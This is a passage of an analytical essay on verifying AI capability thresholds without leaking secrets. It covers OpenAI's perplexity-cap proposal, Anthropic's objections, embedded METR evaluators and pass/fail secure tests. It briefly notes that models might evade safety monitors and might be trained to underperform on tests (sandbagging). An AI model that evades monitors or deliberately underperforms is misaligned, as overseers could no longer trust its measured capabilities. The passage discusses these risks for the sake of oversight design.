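A competitor can learn more from the explanation than from the announcement. Suppose it had read METR's assessment and held the following beliefs, with probabilities invented for illustration:

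| Anthropic's position | Competitor's probability | Fits "we have met the threshold" | Fits the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has already observed the speed-up | 60% | Yes | No |
| Only expects it | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | 5% | No | No |

The bare announcement has a probability of 95 percent, so it conveys −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. The full explanation has a probability of 35 percent, so it conveys about 1.5 bits. From the explanation, the competitor learns that Anthropic does not yet claim to have seen the required speed-up but is confident enough about its next models to act. This gives the competitor a rough upper limit on the current speed-up and a rough lower limit on the speed-up Anthropic expects from those models.

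These limits are soft, because the company is reporting a judgement. It might have seen strong signs of acceleration but declined to call them an observation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, after reading the assessment and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement may partly depend on what counts towards the threshold. If the pace of progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8.

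Inspectors can't check an expectation about a future model by measurement, because the model doesn't exist yet, but they can examine the reasoning behind the expectation. Mowshowitz notes that METR's evaluators saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's measurements. A developer could also publish a hash of its forecast and show evaluators the forecast later, which would prove that nobody had altered it.

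### Perplexity as a limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They took their suggested yardstick from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had argued for it eight days earlier.

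*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. It applies to a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large body of text, and before later training with rewards. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the testers look up the probability pᵢ that it gave to the token that really came next. Over n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Researchers also call this number the loss. OpenAI put it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, its 2022 model, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures use natural logarithms, as the formula does, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a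 probability of 37 percent, and 0.76 means 47 percent.

Perplexity meets two of Johnson's requirements better than most capability tests. Calculating it doesn't require anyone to judge an answer, and the number alone reveals little about how the developer built the model. It also suits regulators who are used to compute thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling made pretraining fairly easy to govern, because officials could track the chips and energy it used and roughly predict the resulting capabilities.

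But OpenAI published a curve covering four years, which reveals much more than "above the limit" or "below the limit". Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that the curve gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but argues that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the curve. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, so a rival can estimate when the company might reach the range OpenAI considers transformative.

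Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later training. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI used a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

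### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

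| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. This is a serious objection to using loss to cap capability, because a cap has to rule out models that are too capable, and three models with the same loss differed by 22 points.

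Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. If an agreement capped only pretraining, developers could stop pretraining at the cap and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The definition also allows a simpler trick, which is to change the average loss by dividing text into tokens differently. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and the model's losses on it add up to 990, an average of 0.99. If the developer divided the same passage into 1,300 shorter tokens and the total stayed at 990, the average would fall to 0.76, although the model predicted the passage no better. A developer that wanted to keep its average loss above an agreed minimum could do the reverse and use fewer, longer tokens.

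Each company also now measures loss on its own private code, so a limit of 0.75 would mean different things at different companies. A shared text would make the scores easier to compare, but developers would have to keep it out of their training data, and somebody would have to check that they had. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay by Altman and Brockman names no outside verifier.

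Kaplan's own disclosure shows how much a chart can reveal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes the chart as including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of the best one Anthropic had released. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. He added that people often overestimated the figure. A rival that had overestimated it learned more from this "at most" statement than one that had guessed correctly. McCandlish's disclosure also shows that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss some of the most capable models.

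Kaplan proposes replacing a single cap with a combination of a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating research. This would cover more of what matters, but it would require the judgements that perplexity avoids. Kaplan wants auditors inside the companies to verify the results.

### A barrier made of people

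Such auditors already work at Anthropic. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are to examine this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

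*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff received equipment and workspace from Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can, however, require them to redact some sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

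These evaluators do the job of an information barrier. They take in secrets and let out a conclusion, but they differ from a machine such as the AVNG in almost every other way:

| | AVNG | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Radiation from one container | Internal data, tools and interviews |
| Releases | Three yes-or-no answers | Written findings, after redaction |
| Unexpected evidence | Ignores it | Can investigate it |
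| Secrets afterwards | Erases them | Remember them |
| How outsiders can check | Measure a known sample | Compare with another team that has access |

The best argument for using people is that they can investigate. METR found that the estimate behind "not yet by a factor of 2" was nearly 2. A machine programmed to report "below 2" would never have disclosed that. People can also explain how sure they are and criticise the question.

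The same freedom makes evaluators harder to trust. The developer can't erase an evaluator's memory, so certification (the host's check against leaks) depends on contracts and reputation, while authentication (the inspector's check on honesty) depends on the evaluator's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

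Gyges wrote before METR published its November findings, which went further than Anthropic's August report. These findings are good evidence that the evaluators were willing to contradict the company, but they don't remove the objection about authority. During the study, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. Readers also can't detect errors in the redacted analysis. Several teams with the same access could check each other's work, as long as each reached its conclusions separately.

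### Tests that release only a pass or a fail

A machine could take over part of the evaluators' work. The isolated computers that Cankaya proposed for checking AI workloads could be adapted to capability tests:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, and the inspector publishes a hash of a secret set of tasks.
2. Both load their data into isolated computers that neither can read.
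3. The computers run the model, grade its answers and compare the score with an agreed threshold.
4. They release "above" or "below" and erase everything else.

This barrier would have to protect the inspector's secrets as well as the developer's, whereas a warhead inspector usually has none. The inspector's test tasks would have to stay secret because a developer that saw them could train a model to pass or fail, and published tasks about weapons could help attackers.

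The computers could use a detailed score internally even if they released only one answer. In work on measuring AI research ability, METR (2026) explains that differences between models can be detected with fewer observations if each task has a continuous score rather than a binary one. Measurement error would still matter near the threshold. With 400 tasks scored pass or fail and a threshold of 50 percent, the typical error is 2.5 percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would score above the threshold about 2 percent of the time, and one at 49 percent about a third of the time. As with plutonium, repeated tests near the threshold would gradually reveal the score.

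In principle, cryptographic proofs could replace the isolated computers. The system that proves one output of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes would need up to 100 hours for 400 such outputs. Leading models are much larger, and many important tasks involve hours of work with other software, so these proofs are not yet practical for the claims that matter most.

Better cryptography would not solve the problem of the lower bound either, because it could prove that a particular model scored 45 percent on a particular test, but not that nobody could get a higher score from it. A developer can train a model to do badly on a type of task, whereas plutonium emits neutrons at the same rate whether or not it is being inspected. To guard against this, the inspector needs to try different prompts, tools and further training, which requires much freer access than the fixed test allows.

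The parties could instead verify a simpler claim, as the Trilateral Initiative did. According to Faisal, Amodei has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. Access logs could show whether anyone used a model during that period. The inspector would still have to confirm that the logs were complete and that the developer had declared every model, but nobody would have to decide how capable the model was.

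### Whether the public should see only a level

Coarse public levels have several advantages. A developer that announces which safeguards a model needs gives rivals little idea of how it trained the model or how far ahead it is. If every leading model has passed a level, rivals learn almost nothing from the announcement. Officials can also learn from the level what the developer has promised to do next, which they can't learn from a list of benchmark scores. A developer that can publish a level without the evidence behind it also has less reason to avoid tests that might produce bad results.

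A threshold test gives no warning before a model crosses the threshold. The public answer is the same at 1.97 as at 1.2, even though a government might have only weeks to prepare once a model reaches 1.97. Warhead inspectors can accept this because a pit's mass doesn't change between visits. AI models improve quickly, so a model's distance from the threshold is often the most useful thing to know, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal it.

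A third category, such as "within 25 percent of the threshold", would have warned readers in August. The developer would give up some secrecy, since each announcement would reveal at most about 1.6 bits on average instead of 1. The parties would have to fix the width of the category in advance, because a developer that chose it afterwards could set it to exclude an awkward result. They would also need a rule for uncertain estimates. For a safety threshold, it would be reasonable to report "near" whenever the evaluators could not rule it out.

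More categories would still not show whether the evidence was sound. The public and the developer's competitors read the same reports, so anything that helps a citizen check METR's reasoning may also help a rival. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of publishing the study, but suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version. Lawmakers could examine it in private, as they do other secrets, so more people outside the company could challenge the conclusions.
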